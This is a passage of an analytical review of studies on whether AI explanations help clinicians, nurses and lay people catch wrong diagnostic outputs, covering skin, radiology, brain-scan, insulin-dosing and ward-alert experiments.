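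Greater expertise doesn't always make explanations more useful. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. However, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports that in skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Both results would make sense if explanations mainly help people who know enough to check them but still need them. This is only a possibility, because the tasks and explanations differed.

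### Knowledge of AI

Users may understand the medicine and still misread the explanation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and other risk factors. In the study, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students each read about four invented patients, with the predicted risk of stomach or gullet cancer and scores for the factors behind it.

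Some scores came from SHAP and others from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which calculates how much the risk would change if one factor alone returned to a healthy person's value. A short text explained how to read the scores. Participants then had to name the most important factor and choose the correct description of the scores from four options, which guessing would get right 25% of the time. The figures in this table for choosing the right description are converted from the odds that Rago and colleagues report.

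| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Named the most important factor in at least three of four cases | 72% | 86% |
| Chose the right description of SHAP scores | 32% | 24% |
| Chose the right description of Occlusion-1 scores | 24% | 39% |
| Rated their own understanding of the SHAP chart (0 to 10) | 5.6 | 6.2 |

Most people could find the biggest bar on the chart, but hardly anyone knew what its length meant. Only the medical students with the simpler scores did clearly better than guessing. Both groups still rated their understanding a little above the middle of the scale. Medical training helped less than one might expect, although the students, whose average age was 22, don't represent experienced doctors.

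The numbers are confusing. One of the invented patients is a 65-year-old heavy smoker who has trouble swallowing, and QCancer gives her a risk of 31.9%. In the simpler explanation, trouble swallowing raises this risk by 30.8 points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3. Together these add up to more than 110 points. The calculation is correct because the factors work in combination, as lactate and respiratory rate did in the earlier example. But someone who reads each score as a share of the risk, which was one of the wrong options, can't make sense of the total.

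Rago and colleagues didn't ask participants whether the predictions were right, so their study can't show that misreading the scores leads to bad decisions. It often may not, since a physician who learns that trouble swallowing is the main factor can ask the patient about it without knowing how the software calculated 30.8. Misreading the scores matters more when the user relies on their size, for instance to decide that a factor is too small to be worth checking.

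Users can also misunderstand what a display shows. One of the doctors surveyed by Hicks and colleagues wanted red for disease and green for healthy tissue, but the colours showed whether an area supported the software's prediction. If the software wrongly called a bowel healthy, the supporting colour would mark the areas that made it look healthy. A doctor who took that colour to mean disease would draw the opposite conclusion about those areas.

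### Clinics without tests or specialists

A reason that one hospital can check in minutes may be impossible to check elsewhere. If the alarm is attributed to high lactate, a hospital nurse can send another blood sample, but a clinic without a laboratory cannot check the level. A breathing rate of 28 is easy to check anywhere with a watch.

*Designing AI tools to advance health equity* considers explanations critical in poorer countries because tests and specialists are scarce there. Clinicians in these countries also see many patients, often without electronic records, and arguably lack time most of all. They do need explanations, but an explanation can't replace a missing test. With fewer tests, staff can also check fewer of the reasons the software gives, so software for these clinics would have to give reasons that a person can confirm by looking, counting or asking.

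Partnership on AI's *Explainable AI in Practice* describes a project in Brazil with a similar aim, carried out with Portal Telemedicina, a company that connects more than 500 clinics to major hospitals. Technicians at the clinics record ECGs, and clinicians elsewhere read them. When a recording was too poor to read, the clinicians often found out only after the patient had gone home, and some patients lived far away. The company therefore designed software that flags a poor recording at once. After interviewing executives, developers and technicians, Partnership on AI chose a heat map to show the technician which part of the recording caused the flag.

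The technician can act on this without a cardiologist, because the patient is still there and repeating the recording both checks for the problem and fixes it. This use of an explanation is promising, but the project has so far described interviews and a planned study, not results. The technician might also do just as well with the flag alone.

Evidence on clinical AI from poorer countries is scarce. A review cited in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* found that all the clinical evaluations of AI it covered took place in high-income countries, and 91% of them in hospitals or specialist care. The paper does mention a trial of childhood cataract screening in which diagnosis took 2.8 minutes with AI support and 8.5 minutes with clinicians alone. It also mentions a prototype in Indonesia for judging heart disease risk, which improved assessments and statin prescribing and shortened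 decisions. These results concern the tools as a whole, so they can't show whether an explanation helped anyone reject a wrong output.

### What the remedies cost

Hospitals can try to make staff think harder, shorten what they have to read or teach them more, but all three take up staff time, which is already short.

#### Deciding before seeing the AI

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that users have to think before they can accept its answer. The software may prompt the physician to enter a diagnosis before it shows its own, or make the user wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such designs made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The designs therefore reduced overreliance partly by making people more reluctant to follow the AI at all. Participants also performed best with the designs they liked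 and trusted least, so a hospital that chose its software by staff satisfaction would probably reject the better designs.

On the invented ward, suppose the nurse must write down her own impression before she sees the alarm's reasons, which adds a minute to each guided check. She then has time to check only seven or eight of the ten alerts. To still catch 4.2 false alerts, she would have to catch 80% of the false ones she checks instead of 60%. Forcing makes more sense for a physician who reads scans at a desk, where another minute doesn't delay anyone's emergency treatment.

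Fok and Weld discuss a gentler version in which the software gives evidence for and against several options but recommends none. The physician then has no recommendation to simply accept. This version would also meet the need to compare pneumonia with heart failure, but it gives the physician more to read.

#### Showing the details only on request

A layered explanation starts with a line or two and lets the user open the rest. How much time this saves depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose the first layer tells the nurse whether an alert comes with a fresh abnormality. As in the earlier example, 80% of real alerts and 20% of false ones come with one. Reading the first layer takes her half a minute per alert, or five of her 30 minutes, which leaves time for four full checks. She spends these on alerts without a fresh abnormality, 90% of which are false. She catches about 3.2 false alerts,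 the same as if she had skipped the first layer and fully checked any five alerts.

Sorting doesn't help her because most of the alerts are false. If only two of the ten were false, about three alerts would lack a fresh abnormality, and half of those would be false. She could check all three and catch 1.4 false alerts on average, compared with 0.9 without sorting. Layers are therefore more useful with an accurate system, where the few outputs worth checking are hard to find.

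Junior staff may need the deeper layers of an explanation more than senior staff do, but may open them less. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* reports that senior clinicians who used AICare checked significantly more than junior ones. Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations often take more time and effort to use well, and can strengthen a user's existing biases.

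#### Training

A two-hour course takes as much time as pausing for one minute on each of 120 alerts. On a busy ward, training can soon become the quicker remedy if it works, because it isn't repeated with every alert. Clinicians say they want training. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands and concluded that training on AI is crucial to its success in healthcare. The interviewees also worried about how AI tools would fit into their work.

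A few minutes of instruction don't seem to be enough to understand these explanations. The doctors in the polyp survey had watched a short introduction to both kinds of heat map, and several still found one kind confusing, though one doctor wrote that "after a while you get a hang of it". The participants in the cancer-risk study had a description of the scores beside every chart but mostly failed to recognise it afterwards. Even much more training may not prevent overreliance. Röber and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists tended to rely too much on AI systems with explanations.

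The course's content probably matters more than its length. A nurse who learns how SHAP averages over combinations of inputs still can't tell which alarms are false. But if she learns that the alarm often sounds for patients who have just walked back from the bathroom, she can ask whether the patient has just done so and, if so, count their breathing again after a few minutes' rest.

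## Can physicians tell good explanations from bad ones?

Physicians usually know more about diagnosis and treatment than nurses or managers do, so they should have the best chance of noticing a bad explanation. Researchers have not always tested this. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that studies of explainable AI often rely on automated measures instead of evaluation by users. Several recent experiments, however, gave physicians explanations along with AI outputs that were sometimes wrong.

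The most useful comparison in such an experiment is between physicians who saw the AI's output with reasons and physicians who saw the output alone, because it can show whether the reasons improved discrimination. Comparing physicians who saw both with physicians who had no AI can't show this, because any gain may have come from the output alone.

### Skin diseases in photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one with lay people and one with primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. The 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The 153 physicians, who had six years' experience on average, saw 12 photographs of various skin diseases and typed in up to three diagnoses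 for each. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays, all of which showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. Three also showed an explanation, which was a heat map, a set of similar images or a paragraph of reasons written by the language model GPT-4V. Some participants diagnosed each photograph before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction first.

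With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | -14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | -15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | -17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | -21.1 | +7.7 |

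There were only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons therefore raised lay people's agreement with the AI by 4.8 percentage points when it was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. The reasons persuaded people but did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. They still gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, written reasons would give worse results than the prediction alone if the AI were right in less than about 58% of cases.

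Lay people did surprisingly well with poor text explanations when the AI was right. They did about 12 points better than with a heat map and about 9 points better than with similar images. Three dermatologists had rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

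GPT-4V rarely cited signs that weren't in the photograph. More often, it cited criteria that were only partly met or hard to see. It once mistook a dysplastic nevus, a noncancerous mole that can look irregular, for melanoma and explained the prediction by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Such a statement can be true and still be weak evidence for melanoma. The dermatologists showed only fair to moderate agreement on which explanations were good, so even specialists may not share a clear standard.

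#### Were the physicians resilient?

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. The AI raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. Physicians' first diagnoses improved most with the prediction alone (about 26 points) and least with written reasons (about 18 points). The 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better.

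When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any display, but it started at 11.5% and had little room to fall. The 153 physicians made about 380 diagnoses with wrong AI advice. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, they would have got only about 44 right without the AI, or 11 for each display. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's mistakes, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article about the study, describes their expertise as a firewall. But a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would be wrong both times, so accuracy can't be used to measure how often this happened.

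The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. The AI was right in 79% of cases, but with its help the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only about 33%, so they put the AI's correct answer first in at most about two-fifths of the cases where it had one. Physicians who give little weight to an AI's advice will avoid many of its mistakes without recognising them.

To check whether expertise made the difference, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). However, less skilled people are more likely to meet this definition even if they don't defer to the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of cases right would still be labelled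 deferential about three times in four. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI.

The physicians' confidence is better evidence that written reasons helped. Without AI, confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08). With written reasons, the correlation was 0.49, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.018). Written reasons helped even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. This could matter because a physician who realizes she may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist. DHInsights interprets the result to mean that physicians were better able to tell when to be confident and when to be cautious.

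That interpretation may go too far. A correlation of 0.49 over hundreds of separate diagnoses would have a far smaller p-value than the 0.010 the researchers report, so each data point probably averages several diagnoses. If each point is one physician, the result shows that more confident physicians were more accurate, but not that a physician knew which of her own diagnoses to doubt.

#### Who should go first?

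According to the preprint's summary, seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. But overall, the order did not significantly affect final accuracy. Physicians who saw the suggestion first were 2 points less accurate, with an interval from 9.1 points worse to 5 points better.

The main evidence for an effect of order is the number of deferential participants. Their share rose most among physicians who saw written reasons, by 19 points, but each combination of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so the rise amounts to three or four people. Zewe's suggestion to ask users for their own diagnosis first is a sensible precaution, but this experiment supports it only weakly. Research on older diagnostic software points the other way, since suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis and had little effect afterwards.

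### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) gave a more favourable result for written reasons. Its participants were 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each typed a diagnosis for the same 20 patients, based on a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan.

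A control group of 24 radiologists worked without AI. The others saw answers from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation (24 radiologists), a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief reason for each (30), or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons (23). The researchers kept GPT-4's mistakes in all three formats. Radiologists who saw the list were counted as following the AI only if their answer matched its first diagnosis.

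| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% (first), 80% (any of five) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | 5.0 (-1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (-4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| **How often radiologists followed the AI** | | | |
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
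| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasons helped radiologists judge when to follow the AI and when to override it. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasons are compared with the list. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses whether these came with step-by-step reasons or with a short answer and a faulty explanation.

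The step-by-step group also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was faulty (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). These percentages are possible only if eight of the 16 right diagnoses came with faulty explanations. The radiologists seem to have judged the diagnosis rather than the argument for it. This led them to the right answer in these cases, but it doesn't show that they could recognise a bad explanation.

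Part of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 gave one more correct diagnosis in 20 when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a short answer. If radiologists would otherwise always have got that case wrong, the extra diagnosis could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step group stayed ahead when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct (p = 0.016). But there was no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The researchers note that this check excludes the cases where AI support made more difference.

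The list of five did surprisingly badly. Radiologists often accepted its first diagnosis when it was wrong, even though Fok and Weld's argument about verification suggests that physicians need to see the evidence for several diagnoses to choose between them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. Alternatively, the list's wrong diagnoses may have been more tempting. Its first choice was wrong in seven cases, compared with five for the short answer and four for the step-by-step format, so the three groups did not face the same mistakes.

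Radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so their opinions would not have led a hospital to the one with the best results.

### Why do the two studies differ?

The primary care physicians appeared to do 8.1 points worse with written reasons than with little or no explanation, while the radiologists appeared to do 7.2 points better. The two confidence intervals overlap between 0.3 and 4.4 points, so written reasons could have had a small benefit in both studies. If the true effect were the same in both studies, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. This is some evidence of a real difference, but not much, since the two studies were singled out because they disagree.

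Earlier experiments also had mixed results. *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, from AuntMinnieEurope, describes one of the first studies of how explanations affect physicians with different amounts of expertise. The researchers suggested that doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who don't specialize in reading X-rays, might benefit most from AI advice. In a study by McDuff and colleagues, which Spitzer and colleagues cite, physicians who saw a language model's list of possible diagnoses sometimes did worse than the model alone.

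The AI's error rate probably doesn't explain the difference, because the AI was wrong in about 21% of cases for the primary care physicians and in 20% to 25% for the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons or a short answer. Larger differences in error rate can matter. In a skin study by Groh and colleagues, an AI that was right 84% of the time narrowed the gap in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin, while one that was right 47% of the time widened it.

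Specialty is a more likely cause. The radiologists were working in their own field, while the primary care physicians were diagnosing skin diseases they rarely got right without help. A specialist who has overlooked a diagnosis may recognise it when the AI names it and gives a reason. But specialty can't be the only cause, because the primary care physicians gained more from the prediction alone than the radiologists gained from any format.

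The tasks also differed in how easily physicians could check the reasons. The radiology cases came with a written description, which sometimes included the findings from the scan. One description mentioned a mass in the eye socket and several in the liver, and GPT-4 cited both as signs of a cancer that had spread. A radiologist could confirm that both were in the description by rereading a few lines. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, so to check a rash's texture or border, they had to repeat the visual judgement they had already found hard.

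The two studies also generated the written reasons differently. In the skin study, GPT-4V wrote reasons for predictions that another model had already made, so it explained wrong predictions as well as right ones. Its instructions may also have encouraged a confident tone. In the radiology study, GPT-4 produced the diagnosis and the reasons together, and its diagnoses were slightly better when it reasoned step by step. The short answers in that study averaged 63 words and could include a brief reason, so the study mainly compared longer reasons with shorter ones.

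Neither study is large enough to show whether reasons help physicians catch mistakes. Each has only about 95 decisions in which physicians saw wrong advice with full written reasons. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses at nearly the same rates, 30.4% and 30.6%, but the true rates could differ by ten percentage points in either direction.

Differences in the tasks and in how the reasons were produced seem the most likely causes of the disagreement, but no experiment has varied them separately. The studies disagree only about overall accuracy. Neither shows that written reasons helped physicians reject more wrong diagnoses than the AI's answer alone did.

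### Deliberately faulty reasons for an insulin dose

Researchers can also test whether physicians notice bad explanations by deliberately showing them some. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this with software that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The software explains each dose by listing the factors that raised or lowered it, such as earlier blood glucose readings and insulin doses.

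Eight clinicians, four junior and four senior, chose doses for 40 patients, first without AI, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those of three specialists.

| | No AI | AI's dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the specialists' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
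| Clinicians' confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate with the dose and explanation than without AI, but not significantly more accurate than with the dose alone. The improvement was significant for junior clinicians and minimal for senior ones, although both groups became more confident. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order with the same patients, so practice may have contributed to the gains.

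For ten patients, the researchers replaced the explanation with a faulty one but still showed the AI's dose. They shuffled the factors and their effects at random, so that high blood glucose might appear as a reason for less insulin. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled explanations resembled a plausible but rare case. The clinicians didn't know the explanations were faulty. These explanations weakened the AI's benefit and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior clinicians.

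A placebo effect alone would have produced the same benefit with shuffled reasons as with sensible ones, so this result shows that the content of an explanation can matter, at least when it is absurd. But it doesn't show whether the clinicians detected the fault, because He and colleagues measured the benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. The score could fall because a clinician accepted a nonsensical reason and chose a worse dose, or because a clinician spotted the nonsense and reasonably became less sure. This part of the study had eight clinicians and ten patients and reported no test of the difference, so it can only suggest what a larger study should measure.

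The unshuffled explanations have another problem: doctors had helped revise the explanation method until its results agreed with medical knowledge. In one example, after a patient's dose before lunch was halved, blood glucose after lunch rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation listed this combination as a reason for less insulin, and the revised one listed it as a reason for more. The revision changed the explanation but not the dosing model. If the model had treated the combination as a reason for less insulin, the revision hid a warning sign, as the substituted reasons in the blackout software could.

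### Brain scans with the bleeding marked

An explanation on a brain scan can show a radiologist where to look. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, studied 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each participant looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 CT scans, in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, and one with the prediction and annotations on the scan.

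*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version of the study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants included 50 radiologists, and the AI was wrong in 20% of cases. Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance and confidence, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). Someone who would get 80% of such scans right alone would get about 88% right with this help.

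This is good evidence that an annotated AI can help, but the odds ratio compares annotated advice with no AI at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations. It also covers only correct advice, so it can't show whether a misplaced mark misled participants more than a wrong prediction alone. Participants were 1.8 seconds quicker per scan with annotated advice than without AI, but the difference wasn't significant (the interval ran from 3.8 seconds quicker to 0.2 seconds slower).

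Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. Which error does more harm depends partly on how often the AI is right. If an AI gives 40 correct outputs and ten wrong ones, a radiologist who rejects 10% of the correct ones loses the benefit of four, while one who accepts 30% of the wrong ones accepts only three. With a less accurate AI, the same error rates could make accepting wrong advice the bigger problem.

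Underreliance was also the more common problem in *Calibrating Reliance*, which reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans and ECGs. The AI's advice, which participants saw after making their own diagnosis, raised average accuracy by only two points. A hospital that tries to protect patients by making physicians more suspicious of AI could therefore do harm. Where the AI is usually right, an explanation may be most useful for showing a doubtful physician that a finding is there.

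### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Physicians might learn from experience which AI outputs they should accept, even if they can't tell from the explanation. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this kind of learning in two online experiments with 223 physicians. The AI labelled patients without giving reasons, so the experiments tested advice rather than explanations.

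The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". The AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients recovered and 20% of untreated ones did. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference in recovery rates as the correct rating.

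| | Correct rating | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share given the drug | – | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rating | 50 | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share given the drug | – | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rating | 0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels and then rated the drug as more effective for the patients they had treated more often. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to see what happened without the drug. But having too few untreated patients for comparison can't fully explain the results, because in the second experiment they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and still rated the useless drug at 47.

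The researchers had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public, so medical training apparently did little to prevent it. But the physicians may have had some reason to trust the labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that participants probably assumed the AI had already been validated, and one physician's 60 patients would be weak evidence against a large trial. Physicians also normally have a patient's history to consider. Their error about the useless drug is harder to excuse, because the AI had claimed only that one group would respond better than the other.

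On a real ward, an AI's advice can influence the evidence in the same way. If physicians treat every patient the AI flags for sepsis, each recovery may seem to confirm both the warning and its explanation. But some of these patients would have recovered without treatment because they never had sepsis. A hospital therefore can't assume that physicians will learn to recognise bad explanations just by using the system.

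### What physicians can detect

Physicians seem most likely to catch a fault when they can see evidence that contradicts the AI. In Xu and colleagues' examples, people did better than the AI when a photograph showed atypical symptoms or unexpected features, while the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle. Similarly, when an AI marks a bleed on a scan, a radiologist can check whether the mark is in the right place. In the invented ward alarm example, a physician could easily reject a warning based on another patient's lactate result.

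Subtle flaws in plausible arguments are much harder to detect. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses just as readily when the reasons were faulty. The cardiologists in Siena had similar trouble with faulty explanations of ECGs, as did CORA's users with citations that seemed to support wrong answers. In all three cases, the explanation used familiar medical terms and concerned the right kind of evidence. To find the flaw, users would have had to solve much of the case again.

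Physicians can also catch a wrong output without judging the explanation. A radiologist who already knows the diagnosis can reject a different one from the AI, however good its reasons sound. This depends on the physician's own skill, so it works least well in the cases where she most needs the AI's help. Researchers therefore can't assume that the explanation helped every time a physician catches a mistake in an experiment.

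The medical students were somewhat more deferential than the primary care physicians, but the junior clinicians gained more from the insulin explanations than the senior ones did. The results with shuffled insulin explanations suggest that junior clinicians may also be harmed more by bad explanations. A hospital that tests an explanation successfully with senior specialists therefore can't assume it is safe for the junior doctors who use it at night.

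### From test cases to patients

These experiments differ from ordinary practice in ways that could make physicians look better or worse. The primary care physicians had to name a disease from a photograph, without touching the rash or asking how long it had been there. In a clinic, they could do both and might catch more of the AI's mistakes. The radiologists had no time limit and no other patients waiting. Yesil notes that interruptions, fatigue and legal liability could worsen both overreliance and underreliance in a real emergency department.

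How often the AI is wrong also matters. In the skin, radiology and brain-scan experiments, roughly one output in five was wrong, so participants saw mistakes often enough to stay alert. A hospital's AI may be wrong too rarely for physicians to keep checking its output.

Some designs come closer to the way physicians use AI at work, where they can ignore it or look something up. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice or ordinary medical sources as they saw fit. One group had unaltered advice, and the other had advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The errors were much more frequent than in the other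 experiments, however, and the trial did not compare advice with and without reasons.

The exact rates in these studies are unlikely to carry over to a hospital. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons, but there were only four such diagnoses, and more tempting ones would have given a higher figure. Comparisons between displays may carry over better if the hospital's physicians have similar expertise and the same chance to check the reasons. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai could test this with the insulin software, which it has used since December 2022. Clinicians there click a button to open the explanation, so the hospital could compare doses chosen with and without it, including cases where the recommended dose was wrong.

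## How do nurses judge explanations of alerts?

The physicians in these experiments saw the AI's output and reasons directly, but on a ward, a physician often hears about an alert only because a nurse has decided to phone. The nurse can therefore use an explanation both to decide whether the patient is really getting worse and to give reasons to a physician who can see neither the screen nor the patient. The same explanation can be good for one purpose and useless for the other.

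Nurses know different things from physicians because they are with the same patients for whole shifts, often several days in a row. Nurses interviewed for *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring* found it easier to recognise deterioration in patients they had nursed before, because they knew what was normal for those patients. Nurses also get so many alerts that several participants in *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* expected staff to ignore new ones unless they were very valuable.

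### From the screen to the phone call

Suppose the invented ward alarm sounds at two in the morning for a man who had bowel surgery two days ago. The screen lists a breathing rate of 28, a heart rate of 112 and his length of stay. The nurse can't use the length of stay, but she remembers that he was breathing 18 times a minute at ten o'clock, so she goes to the bedside and counts. The rate is 28, and he hasn't just been out of bed. He is also sweating and slow to answer her questions, neither of which the alarm can measure.

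If a nurse tells the physician only that the alarm has sounded, the physician knows that the chance of a real deterioration is about 30%. If she says that the patient's breathing rate has risen from 18 to 28 breaths a minute in four hours and that the patient is sweating and slow to answer, the physician can weigh each sign without knowing anything about the software. The sweating and slow answers are especially useful because they are new evidence, whereas the breathing rate helped trigger the alarm.

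The physician could easily count the breathing rate as evidence twice. A fresh abnormality such as this one multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 4, which raises the chance from 30% to 63%. If the nurse says that the alarm flagged the patient's breathing and that she also found it fast, the physician may treat these as two separate findings, multiply the odds by 4 again and put the chance at 87%. Her count rules out a faulty sensor, but otherwise it is the same evidence.

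Hospitals already have a simpler tool for these calls, the early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. A protocol sets out what staff must do at each total. Research on these scores shows how physicians respond to a nurse's reasons, though it doesn't test AI explanations. In *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance*, nurses commonly described escalation as stressful, and one said that doctors often told her to stop calling when she phoned at night. Another said the score gave her the confidence to demand an immediate review. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* reviews interview studies from several countries and describes the score as a "licence to escalate" across professional boundaries.

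The same score can also lead doctors to dismiss a nurse's valid concern. One nurse in the vital signs study said doctors dismissed her worry about a patient because his score was zero. In such cases, nurses gathered other clinical data to support their concern. In *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019) observed care for 55 hours at two hospital sites, where nurses described clinical situations in which the scores failed. *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* cites a finding by Langkjaer and colleagues that neither the scores nor nurses' judgement alone is enough to identify deteriorating patients.

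An AI's risk score could have the same effect on these conversations. A junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools become "bargaining chips" within a clinical team, because people will always trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. No other interviewee raised this, but it fits what nurses say about early warning scores.

### When the physician asks why

DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, trained software called Sepsis Watch to predict sepsis within 12 hours and started using it in the emergency department of Duke's hospital. Rapid response nurses, who specialise in deteriorating patients, reviewed its output on a dashboard and had to phone doctors to pass on its warnings.

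Doctors sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the AI had flagged a patient, the nurse who co-led the team had no good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm", she says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses got doctors to listen by drawing on their clinical expertise and their knowledge of the team's schedules, and by asking how the doctors were doing to gauge their mood. Elish and Watkins call this repair work in *Repairing Innovation* and say that hospitals often overlook and undervalue it.

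Choosing a good moment to call makes a doctor more likely to accept any warning, right or wrong. But a nurse with clinical expertise who reviews the patient's record first can hold back a doubtful alert or find a reason the doctor will recognise. These accounts show that a hospital can keep using an alarm nobody can explain if skilled nurses supply the reasons themselves. They don't show how much timing and expertise each contributed, or whether the nurses passed on real warnings more often than false ones.

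That takes time, and it is harder when the alert gives nurses no starting point. In 2023, UC Davis Health introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, in its bone marrow transplant unit. A nurse with 17 years' experience there called its notifications "vague" in a press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A participant in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing* wanted to know what had led to the notification, what the patient's trend had been before it, and how it related to that patient's situation, all of which a nurse could repeat over the phone.

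### An experiment with predictions and annotations

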